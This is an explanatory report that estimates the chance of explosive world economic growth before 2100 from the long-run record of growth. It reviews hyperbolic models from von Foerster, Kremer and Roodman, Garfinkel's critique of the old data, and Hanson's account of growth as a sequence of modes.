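# The odds of an economic singularity before 2100, judged from the record of growth

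## What would count as a singularity, and what is an outside view?

An economic singularity is a hypothetical change in which the world economy starts growing many times faster than it does today and keeps doing so. The usual measure is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. GWP currently grows by about 3 percent a year. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said in October 2026 that spending on AI was holding growth near that figure (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*).

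People who take a singularity seriously point out that growth has sped up before. It was close to nil for most of history, and it rose with farming and again with industry. They also argue that artificial intelligence may come to do most of the work that people now do, including the research that produces new technology. Sceptics point to the more recent past. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that output per person in the United States has grown by a steady average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and that world population growth is slowing. A conventional forecaster would expect from facts like these that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less this century.

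### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. An economy would reach one if it doubled in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to only 40 years, so output would pass every finite level before year 40. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy. The growth rate can be written as *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. When *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential, or compound. When *B* is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date. In the example, *B* is 1. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, November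 13, 2026. Population growth has since slowed.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that output cannot physically become infinite in finite time, though it could still accelerate strongly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity, and says that researchers who use these curves typically think they fit for a while before some limit takes over. Ord is writing about the capability of AI systems, not world output, but the same mathematics applies to both. Growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any finite date, for instance when the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size. So a record of accelerating growth does not by itself imply a mathematical singularity.

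The economic meaning is looser. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses the word for a boundary that computing and AI might cross, after which economic growth "will accelerate sharply". This leaves open whether the growth rate then settles at a higher level or keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish between a permanent increase in the growth rate, a growth rate that rises without bound but is finite at every date, and infinite output in finite time. The permanent increase has a precedent in the Industrial Revolution, which by their account raised world growth from near zero to more than 2 percent a year.

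Another meaning of "singularity", the one most people know from books and films, is that machines become so intelligent that people can no longer understand or control human affairs. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann, wrote in 1958 of an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) summarizes this idea as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a version of it, the claim that self-improving machines will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He expressly sets aside a family of weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration.

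Machines could become intelligent without making the economy grow much faster. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, but in the same book he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus, who tells the story, thinks these two beliefs are hard to reconcile. From here on, "singularity" means a lasting rise in the growth of world output to many times today's rate, and "mathematical singularity" means the infinite kind.

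### How fast is fast?

"Many times today's rate" is vague, so forecasters have set numerical thresholds. The best known is 30 percent a year, from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu adopted the same definition of "explosive growth", according to *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. Potlogea and Ho (2025) also use it in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, used a lower threshold of 15 percent a year. World growth is near 3 percent, so these thresholds are about ten and five times the present rate.

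Both lines apply to growth in the world as a whole. Single countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones, as Besiroglu notes in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk. A poor country can adopt technology that already exists elsewhere, but the whole world can't. Crossing either line doesn't guarantee that the growth will last. A world rebuilding after a terrible war might grow by 15 percent for a year or two and still be poorer than before the war. A lasting rise to 10 percent would cross neither line, although output would then double about every seven years.

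Growth compounds like interest, so output that grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*n* times as large, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. There are 74 years between 2026 and 2100.

| Growth a year | Doubling time | Output in 2100 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 4.3 |
| 3% | 23 years | 8.9 |
| 15% | 5 years | about 31,000 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 270 million |

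The bottom two rows are hard to believe as forecasts for 2100. The historian Ian Morris, whom FAI cites, observes that even another century of 3.5 percent growth would make the economy some 30 times bigger, and argues that the world lacks the resources for a mere scaled-up copy of the present one. A decade of 30 percent growth should therefore be long enough to count as "lasting", and a singularity need not mean growth at that rate for the rest of the century. If the world grew by 3 percent a year until 2090 and by 30 percent a year for the next ten years, output in 2100 would be about 91 times today's, against 8.9 times if growth stayed at 3 percent.

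Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively, so the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest thinking in levels first. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they have the reader estimate how much richer people will be in 15 years, then convert the answer into a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich. Conversely, 15 percent growth for 15 years would make the world about eight times as rich, and 30 percent growth would make it about 51 times as rich. If growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and they do not argue about 2080 or 2100.

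Even without a singularity, the world in 2100 could look very different from today's. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would not count as a singularity, but if it held until 2100, the world would be about 30 times as rich as it is now.

### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked all the members to write down how long a finished draft would take. Their guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had needed between seven and ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team a little below average, and the book ended up taking eight years.

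In the story Kahneman tells in *Beware the 'inside view'*, Fox had known about the other teams all along and still guessed about two years. This was more than optimism, because he made the guess without using what he knew. An inside view is a forecast made from the details of the present case, such as the chapters already written and the skills of the team. An outside view sets those details aside and is based on how often, or how fast, similar things have happened. Kahneman adds a caution that people who retell the story tend to leave out: the outside view's close match with the outcome was surely a fluke, and the argument for the outside view has to rest on more general grounds.

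*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a technical report that became a journal article in 1979, supplies those grounds. It uses the terms "internal" and "external" approach; the phrase "inside view" appears in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993). A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all. But with 20 independent mishaps, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The completion times of past buildings already reflect the delays from such mishaps, including those that nobody thought to list.

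They tell forecasters to start from the average of similar cases and to move toward the inside view only as far as the accuracy of past inside views justifies. Their example is an editor who expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when novels of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Suppose the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time. That is 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, so the corrected forecast moves 60 percent of the way from 4,000 to 12,000, to 8,800. An editor who did no better than chance would have to forecast 4,000 for every such novel. Nobody has a comparable accuracy score for forecasts of world growth, so forecasters have to judge for themselves how often a detailed and persuasive account of a new technology has correctly predicted a change in the growth rate of the whole economy.

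It is harder to decide which past cases count as similar. Forecasters call the set of past cases a reference class, and Kahneman and Tversky concede that an expert will usually think of several. A new book, for example, could be grouped with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. A broad class has more data than a narrow class of close matches, but its cases may have little in common with the one being forecast.

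The right reference class is much less clear for world growth than for books. If it is the last two centuries in the leading economies, growth has been steady. If it is the last 10,000 years, growth has sharply accelerated at least twice, and Besiroglu argues in Asterisk that acceleration on the scale in dispute is "something of a historical norm". A third class is quantities that once grew explosively, such as world population. Thorstad points out that population grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and that the United Nations now projects it to level off. All three are outside views, so a forecaster who prefers the outside view still has to choose among them.

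It is also unclear whether the outside view applies to a singularity at all. Kahneman and Tversky thought some problems were "essentially unique", with little or no useful record to consult, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukemia would be found. They wrote that long-range forecasts always lack directly relevant data, but they also warned that knowing a case closely makes it seem more unusual than it is. A singularity may be essentially unique, or it may only seem so. The few, badly recorded accelerations of the past are enough for a rough starting point but not much more.

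Roodman built a statistical model of GWP since 10,000 BCE as a deliberately "outside" exercise. In the paper, Roodman writes that exploring an outside view does not mean presuming it should dominate, and that informal friction between perspectives may help a forecaster more than any formula for blending them. Elsewhere Roodman has warned against treating the distinction as a strict dichotomy, or even as a spectrum. A smoothly accelerating curve is arguably an outside view of economic history, a series of separate jumps is arguably another, and someone could take a third from the growth of bacteria. Arguing over which is more "outside" settles nothing. The reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* records a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to drop the terms because people use them in so many senses, but they are still useful when the reference class is stated.

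### From a yearly chance to a chance by 2100

Base rates often come as a chance per year, while the question is about the whole century. The link between them is the hazard rate, the chance that something happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. Take 1 percent a year, purely as an illustration. The chance of getting through one year without a singularity is 0.99, and the chance of getting through 74 in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 74 times, or about 0.48. The chance of a singularity by 2100 is the remainder, about 52 percent. (Adding up 74 separate chances of 1 percent would give 74 percent, which is too high because it counts futures with several arrivals more than once.)

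Small differences in the yearly hazard make a large difference to the chance of a singularity by 2100. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a chance of about 7 percent, 0.5 percent gives 31 percent, and 2 percent gives 78 percent. A 10 percent chance implies an average hazard of about 0.14 percent a year.

The hazard can change over time, so two forecasters can agree on the chance of a singularity by 2100 and still differ by a factor of two about the next decade. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 percent a year for the first 37 years and 1.5 percent for the next 37. The chance by 2100 is about 52 percent, the same as with a constant 1 percent a year. But the chance within the first ten years is about 5 percent, instead of nearly 10.

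Choosing a reference class also means choosing whether to measure the chance of an acceleration per year or per doubling of output. Two accelerations in 10,000 years work out at 0.02 percent a year, which gives only about 1.5 percent by 2100. This calculation gives a year in 5000 BCE the same chance of a breakthrough as a year now, although, as Roodman notes, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019 while the earliest doublings may have taken millennia. If accelerations come from what people produce and invent, it makes more sense to count the chance per doubling. At 3 percent growth the world economy doubles about 3.2 times by 2100, and at 2 percent about 2.1 times. With a hazard of, say, 20 percent per doubling, the chance by 2100 is 51 percent at the faster rate and 38 percent at the slower one, whereas a constant chance per year gives the same result for both.

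## Does the long record of growth point to an explosion?

The world economy is far larger than in ancient times and grows far faster. Some researchers explain both facts by a single process, in which a larger economy produces more new ideas and those ideas make it grow faster still. If that process continues, growth becomes explosive within this century. Others think that growth was slow and roughly steady until something changed around the Industrial Revolution, in which case there is no long trend of acceleration to extend. Which view fits the record better depends to a surprising degree on how many people were alive in the year 1.

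### The population curve of 1960

The best-known early version of the case concerns population rather than output. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they run short of food and space, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering, argued that humans are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature, so its growth rate may rise with its size.

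They fitted a simple curve in which world population multiplied by the number of years left until a fixed date was about 180 billion, so population doubled each time the remaining time halved. The date was late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the curve typically differed from the population estimates by only 7 percent. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of the time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that it was von Foerster's birthday.

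Population has since fallen far below the curve. It was 8.06 billion in 2023, when the curve predicted about 54 billion. Yet in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, population was still above the curve, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. By then, staying on the curve required growth of 3 percent a year, but actual growth had been slowing since it peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968.

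Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. The average fell from about five per woman in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s. The United Nations now expects population to peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko extrapolates a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. That looks too low, because growth of even 0.8 percent a year after 2023 would already have taken population past that level.

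The population curve fitted two thousand years of history closely, then failed within a lifetime. A believer in accelerating growth can reply that population was the wrong thing to measure. As families became smaller, people became richer, and growth in total output slowed much less than population growth did. Judging that reply requires knowing why growth should depend on size.

### More people, more ideas

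The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation in 1993. A world with twice as many people should have about twice as many inventors, and everyone can use their inventions. Any number of farmers can copy a plough's design, even though only one can use a particular plough at a time. Kremer assumed that for most of history, better technology let the land feed more people, and the population grew until income per person fell back to subsistence. The larger population then invented faster still.

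If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage, then the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If income per person also stays at subsistence, population has to grow in step with technology, so its growth rate is proportional to its size. A population ten times as large grows at ten times the rate, which produces von Foerster's curve. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the growth rate rises less than proportionally with population, but it still rises under a wide range of assumptions.

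Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years and found that growth rose with population, slightly more than proportionally in the series that ended in 1960. That result depends on the quality of very old figures. Another test relied on geography. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the bigger regions should have pulled ahead. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out long before.

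The ranking fits the theory well, but it contains only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size, including in their crops and animals. Fitting a growth curve to each region separately would have been a stronger test. Roodman considered this but dropped the idea because the data were too sparse. For example, the standard source has only seven population estimates for the Americas between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

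### How the doublings add up to a date

In the hyperbolic equation, growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*, *B* is 1 in Kremer's simplest case. With a smaller *B*, size affects growth less, but *y* still becomes infinite at a finite date as long as *B* is above zero.

Roodman's estimate of *B* for GWP is close to 0.55. At *B* = 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes 1/1.46, or 0.68, times as long. GWP doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, so the next doubling should take about 13 years, and the ones after that about 9, 6 and 4 years. The infinite series of future doublings adds up to 19 × 0.683 / (1 − 0.683), or about 41 years. By this calculation, output becomes infinite around 2060.

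There is a shortcut for finding the date from the growth rate at any moment:

years left = 1 / (*B* × growth rate)

With *B* = 0.55 and growth of 3 percent a year, about the present rate, 61 years are left, which moves the predicted date from 2060 to 2087. The 19-year doubling implies that growth should have sped up to more than 4 percent by 2019, and it didn't. The theory is the same in both calculations, so the 27-year delay comes from a fairly ordinary shortfall in growth.

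The shortcut also shows when growth would pass this report's thresholds for explosive growth. Growth passes 15 percent a year about 13 years before the curve reaches infinity, and 30 percent about 7 years before. Those dates are 2047 and 2053 if the curve reaches infinity in 2060, and 2074 and 2080 if it does so in 2087. For most of the time before then, nothing unusual would appear to be happening.

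*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a toy example of how an economy's growth could accelerate. The economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Over the next generation, reinvestment adds four units to each input, bringing each to 6 and output to 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

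The acceleration comes from letting the economy invest in its own technology. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, has no such acceleration because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate however large or rich the economy is. Roodman argues that this assumption is convenient but not obviously true, since richer societies spend more on research.

### Roodman's model of the last 12,000 years

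Von Foerster and Kremer worked with population. Roodman's 2020 paper, posted to a preprint server in May 2026, applies the hyperbolic equation to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It also adds random shocks, using mathematics similar to the mathematics banks use to price stock options. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes the growth rate, and the effect can last for centuries. The equation therefore yields a range of possible histories. In one simulated run the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it hasn't exploded by the year 5000.

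Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so *B* is very unlikely to be zero within this model. The model fits the record well, with actual GWP mostly staying between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Simulations that start from 2019 give a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

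That last number is the chance of avoiding the explosion if the equation is right. It leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong, so no forecaster should take it at face value. The range of 16 years also assumes that the equation is right. Roodman reran the model with different data, and some of the results are more informative than the main one.

| Data | *B* | Median date of infinite output |
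|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Roodman tried raising and lowering the old figures, multiplying or dividing the oldest by about 2.7, and it made little difference. The end date of the data matters more. Extending the data by 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, moves the median date of the predicted explosion back by 16 years, from 2031 to 2047.

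The reason is that growth in those years was slower than the model predicted. By the shortcut above, a smooth curve with *B* = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

Roodman looked for such failures deliberately. For each date in the series, the model was fitted only to earlier data and then used to forecast that date.<br>

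Output was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were well below the median. If the equation were right, the high and low values would be scattered at random, but they are clustered in time. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

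Roodman does not expect infinite output, and takes the equation's infinity as a sign that it leaves out something that will start to matter. It may be leaving out delay, since it assumes that every improvement spreads around the world instantly, while real inventions take years to spread. Delays rule out infinite output, but output could still become enormous. The equation may also be leaving out changes in behavior, since it assumes that people always invest the same shares of output, whatever happens around them.

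The third candidate is nature. Roodman added to the model a stock of natural resources that renews slowly and that production uses up. In the simulation, the economy took off as before, the resources then ran down, and output collapsed almost to zero. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, but the simulation shows that an accelerating economy need not keep accelerating. Roodman concludes more broadly that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either boom, most likely because of AI, or crash.

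### How good are the old numbers?

Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars, by multiplying an estimated population of 4 million by $400 per person, a conventional value for bare subsistence. Most of the later population figures up to 1900 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who conceded that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

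Other historians' estimates rarely differ from these by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because historians have tended to copy and adjust one another's figures. A Dutch database of population history puts the possible error at 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Published errors can be larger still. Roodman found that the assumptions behind a 1984 estimate of half a million people in the early Stone Age multiply out to almost ten million.

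Estimates of income are no better. They exist for only a few dates, and between those dates Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. In the resulting series, people become slightly poorer after the Black Death, but historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

The sharpest criticism of the hyperbolic reading starts from these weaknesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He then asked whether the figures, even if accepted, show growth accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

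Population data up to 1700 barely support faster-than-exponential growth. Garfinkel fitted Kremer's equation to these data and got a value for *B* between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. Giving more weight to longer periods pushes *B* clearly above zero, but mainly because of one data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that point, *B* is not clearly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

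Adding the modern data does produce a clearly positive *B*, but a single jump in the growth rate would too. Garfinkel gives the example of a world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2 percent a year afterwards. Fitting the hyperbolic equation to that world gives a *B* well above zero, even though its growth rate changed only once, with no reason to expect another change. A positive *B* over the full record is therefore weak evidence for a continuous trend.

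Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence. Archaeologists can date human remains and charcoal by their radioactive carbon, and the number of finds from each period gives a rough idea of how many people there were. In many regions the finds show a burst of growth, often around the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. That looks more like jumps than smooth acceleration. But Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that these data are useless for the question.

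### One trend or one big change?

Garfinkel leans toward the view that the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works, and says most prominent economic historians do too. Before then, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, burned or fed to animals, so the supply of land limited growth. Coal removed that limit. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 seems to have come from new crops and newly cleared land, and only a little from better machines.

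The location of the Industrial Revolution is also hard to explain with Kremer's theory. If more people mean more ideas, China should have been more likely than Britain to industrialize first, since it had about 30 times as many people and comparable technology. Defenders can reply that ideas spread between countries and that the theory is about the whole world. But institutions clearly matter a great deal as well. For long periods, South Korea's economy has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's, and differences in population do not explain that.

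In a long reply under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted the main complaint about the data and showed how much depends on the population estimate for the year 1. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled over the next 1,500 years, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase for the earlier period, which is believable, and the evidence of acceleration disappears. Roodman's test with raised and lowered figures does not rule this out, because it moves all the old figures in the same direction and would miss an error in a single one.

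Even so, Christiano did not reject acceleration. The main alternative has three eras of constant growth, one each for foraging, farming and industry. It needs a growth rate for each era and dates for the changes between them, while the hyperbolic equation needs only a few numbers. A model with more adjustable numbers will fit almost any history better, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano added that three constant rates fit the data after 1500 very badly. Growth rose over several centuries in that period, which has the best figures.

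Garfinkel answered that the change from farming to industry could take several centuries, so a gradual rise after 1500 fits both views. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also reached Europe, Africa and Asia in this period and fed a surge in population that had little to do with the number of inventors.

Yakovenko's newer fit partly supports both sides. From 1700 to 2000, world population follows a hyperbolic curve closely, as Christiano would expect. But before 1700 it follows a much slower curve, which would not have reached infinity until 3130. The switch is abrupt, with the speed of population growth roughly quadrupling around 1700. Yakovenko attributes it to industry and fossil fuels. The early part of this result deserves caution because it uses the Dutch database, which fills gaps between old estimates with interpolated values. Roodman avoided that database's population figures for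 this reason.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel, in part, that the test should be whether *B* is above zero. Garfinkel had mostly argued against a *B* of 1, the value in Kremer's simplest case, but a *B* of 0.55, or even 0.2, also leads to infinite output at a finite date. Garfinkel agreed. This makes the old data look less damaging to the hyperbolic view, since a range of −0.2 to 0.5 allows a good deal of acceleration as well as none.

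Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit model of random error. A fair comparison needs one, because any curve fits any history if every gap between them can be called noise. But in Roodman's model, which did specify the noise, the 19th century stood out as a break. Roodman conceded that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them have already happened.

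### What survives

Growth has clearly accelerated. By Roodman's figures, GWP doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, or once every 1,300 years on average. It doubled between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019, or once every 30 years. Even if the figure for 10,000 BCE were wrong by a factor of ten, the acceleration would still be large, because the error would add or remove only a little over three doublings.

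The claim that one equation governed growth throughout those 12,000 years is much weaker. It could be true, but the evidence from before 1500 is too poor to tell whether growth followed one equation or went through a single large change. The best-fitting version of the equation also fails to match growth in the 19th century and the last few decades. There is therefore little reason to trust the date of 2047, which comes from extending the curve beyond a period in which the world economy had already fallen behind it.

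Kremer's mechanism holds up better than the predicted date of the singularity, although one part of it no longer works. Rising output used to increase the population, but now it tends to lead to smaller families. Ideas can still spread at almost no cost, and richer societies can still pay for more research, but the number of potential researchers no longer rises automatically with output. The old acceleration could resume only if something other than population growth supplied the extra inventors.

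An economist who relies on past growth should therefore use the long record to challenge the assumption that growth rates hardly ever change, not to forecast an explosion. Christiano's summary of the evidence for a coming takeoff is "maybe, maybe not", and he thinks even this is a large step away from expecting the future to resemble the recent past. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's, argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the case for a possible explosion would weaken somewhat, but not collapse, if growth had come in jumps, as the economist Robin Hanson has proposed, instead of following the smooth curve. A further jump could also produce explosive growth.

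## If growth comes in jumps, is another one due?

The best-known account of growth as a series of jumps is *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which Hanson wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000. It divides the human past into three growth modes, long eras in which output doubled at roughly regular intervals. Growth sped up enormously in the much shorter periods between them. Another jump of the same size would take the world past both thresholds for explosive growth, 15 and 30 percent a year, almost at once.

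### Three speeds of growth

Hanson gave the simplest version of the argument in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. Over about 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from some 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people, doubling about nine times, or once every quarter of a million years. Farmers then doubled their numbers every 900 years or so, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years.

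| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

In the simplest form of the model, growth appears to jump even though all the modes exist from the start and each grows at a constant rate. The faster ones start out too small to notice. Suppose that a new sector makes up a thousandth of a farming economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900. After 75 years the sector is still only about 3 percent of the economy, and the economy as a whole still grows slowly. After 150 years the sector is about half of the economy, and total growth soon approaches the sector's own rate.

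Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output and got an average error of 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve. Hanson's preferred version also lets a new mode either displace the old one or work alongside it. Farming displaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labor. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry was slower. In this version, that transition was only half complete in 2020, and output eventually doubles every 6.3 years. That would mean growth of more than 11 percent a year, while world growth is still near 3 percent.

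### What another jump would look like

If growth sped up by another 60 to 250 times, the world economy would double in between a week and a month, according to the IEEE Spectrum article. But dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. The article's shorter times fit better with the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper, where Hanson's preferred model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simpler model, fitted to the same data, gives 18 days to four years. Even a four-year doubling time would mean growth of 19 percent a year, enough to count as a singularity if it lasted.

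The change would also come with little warning. In a simulation in the 2000 paper, growth first rises noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous 2 million years. Hanson chose 2041 only as an example and expected physical limits to end such growth within a few decades at most.

Roodman points out that the same reasoning, carried further, leads to a mathematical singularity. If every mode lasts ten doublings and grows 100 times as fast as the one before, an industrial mode of 150 years is followed by a mode of 18 months and then one of about five days. Output then becomes infinite within two years of the end of the industrial era. Someone who doubts that growth can explode is therefore no safer assuming jumps than assuming smooth acceleration.

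### Hanson's dates

The hunting era lasted nine doublings and the farming era seven. The industrial era had already lasted ten by 2008, so on this comparison the next jump was overdue. Hanson also looked at animal brains over the last 550 million years, and the largest doubled about 16 times before humans appeared. He calculated that if the industrial era also lasts 16 doublings, the next jump should come by around 2075.

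That date is too early for a 15-year doubling time, because six more doublings after 2008 would last until 2098. At 3 percent growth, a doubling takes 23 years and the sixth would end near 2150. To fit six doublings in before 2075, the economy would have to double every 11 years. In Hanson's preferred model, growth did speed up in this way, and the same comparison gave 2072.

The 2000 paper contains ten possible dates in all, depending on the model and on which past era the industrial one resembles.

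| Model and method of counting | If industry lasts as long as a recent era | If it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum of four modes | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred model, all doublings of output | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred model, only the dominant mode's own doublings | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the dates had passed before the paper came out, five fall between now and 2100, and two come later. Hanson's other writings vary as much. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, said the jump might come within 50 years or so. *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published the same month, arrived at a date of about 2150 from the rising share of capital that goes into making more capital. The 2000 paper called a dramatic change within a century likely, but the abstract of a later version said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

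Hanson also checked what the models would have forecast in 1900. The simple model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because, when fitted to data up to 1900, it placed the transition to industry 40 years later than when fitted to the full data. Its final growth rate was almost the same either way, so Hanson concluded that the models predict the speed of growth more reliably than the timing of transitions, which is what matters for the chance of a singularity by 2100.

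### Counting in years or in doublings

A forecaster can ask how often jumps happen without using exact dates. The answer depends almost entirely on whether the hazard rate, the chance of a jump, is measured per year or per doubling of output. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate that anyone has proposed.

Growth has jumped once since farming began about 12,000 years ago, in the Industrial Revolution. One jump in 12,000 years gives about a 0.6 percent chance of another in the 74 years to 2100. We can also estimate the chance by counting doublings of output instead of years. By Hanson's count, output doubled about 18 times over those 12,000 years, and at 3 percent growth it will double another 3.2 times by 2100. One jump in 18 doublings gives a chance of 1 − e^(−3.2/18), or about 16 percent, which is more than 25 times as high. If growth slows to 2 percent, output will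 double only 2.1 times and the chance falls to 11 percent.

The timing of past jumps fits a count of economic doublings better than a count of years. If jumps were equally likely in every year of the last 2 million, the chance of two falling in the last 12,000 years would be about 1 in 28,000. If the hunting era lasted only 200,000 years, as it may have, the chance would still be about 1 in 280. The first jump came after nine doublings and the second after another seven, a spacing that needs no special explanation.

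There is also a plausible reason for jumps to depend on the economy's size. Hanson suggests that an economy may need a certain size or density before a faster kind of growth becomes possible, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. Paul Christiano made a similar argument in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, proposing to give every doubling a significant chance of an acceleration.

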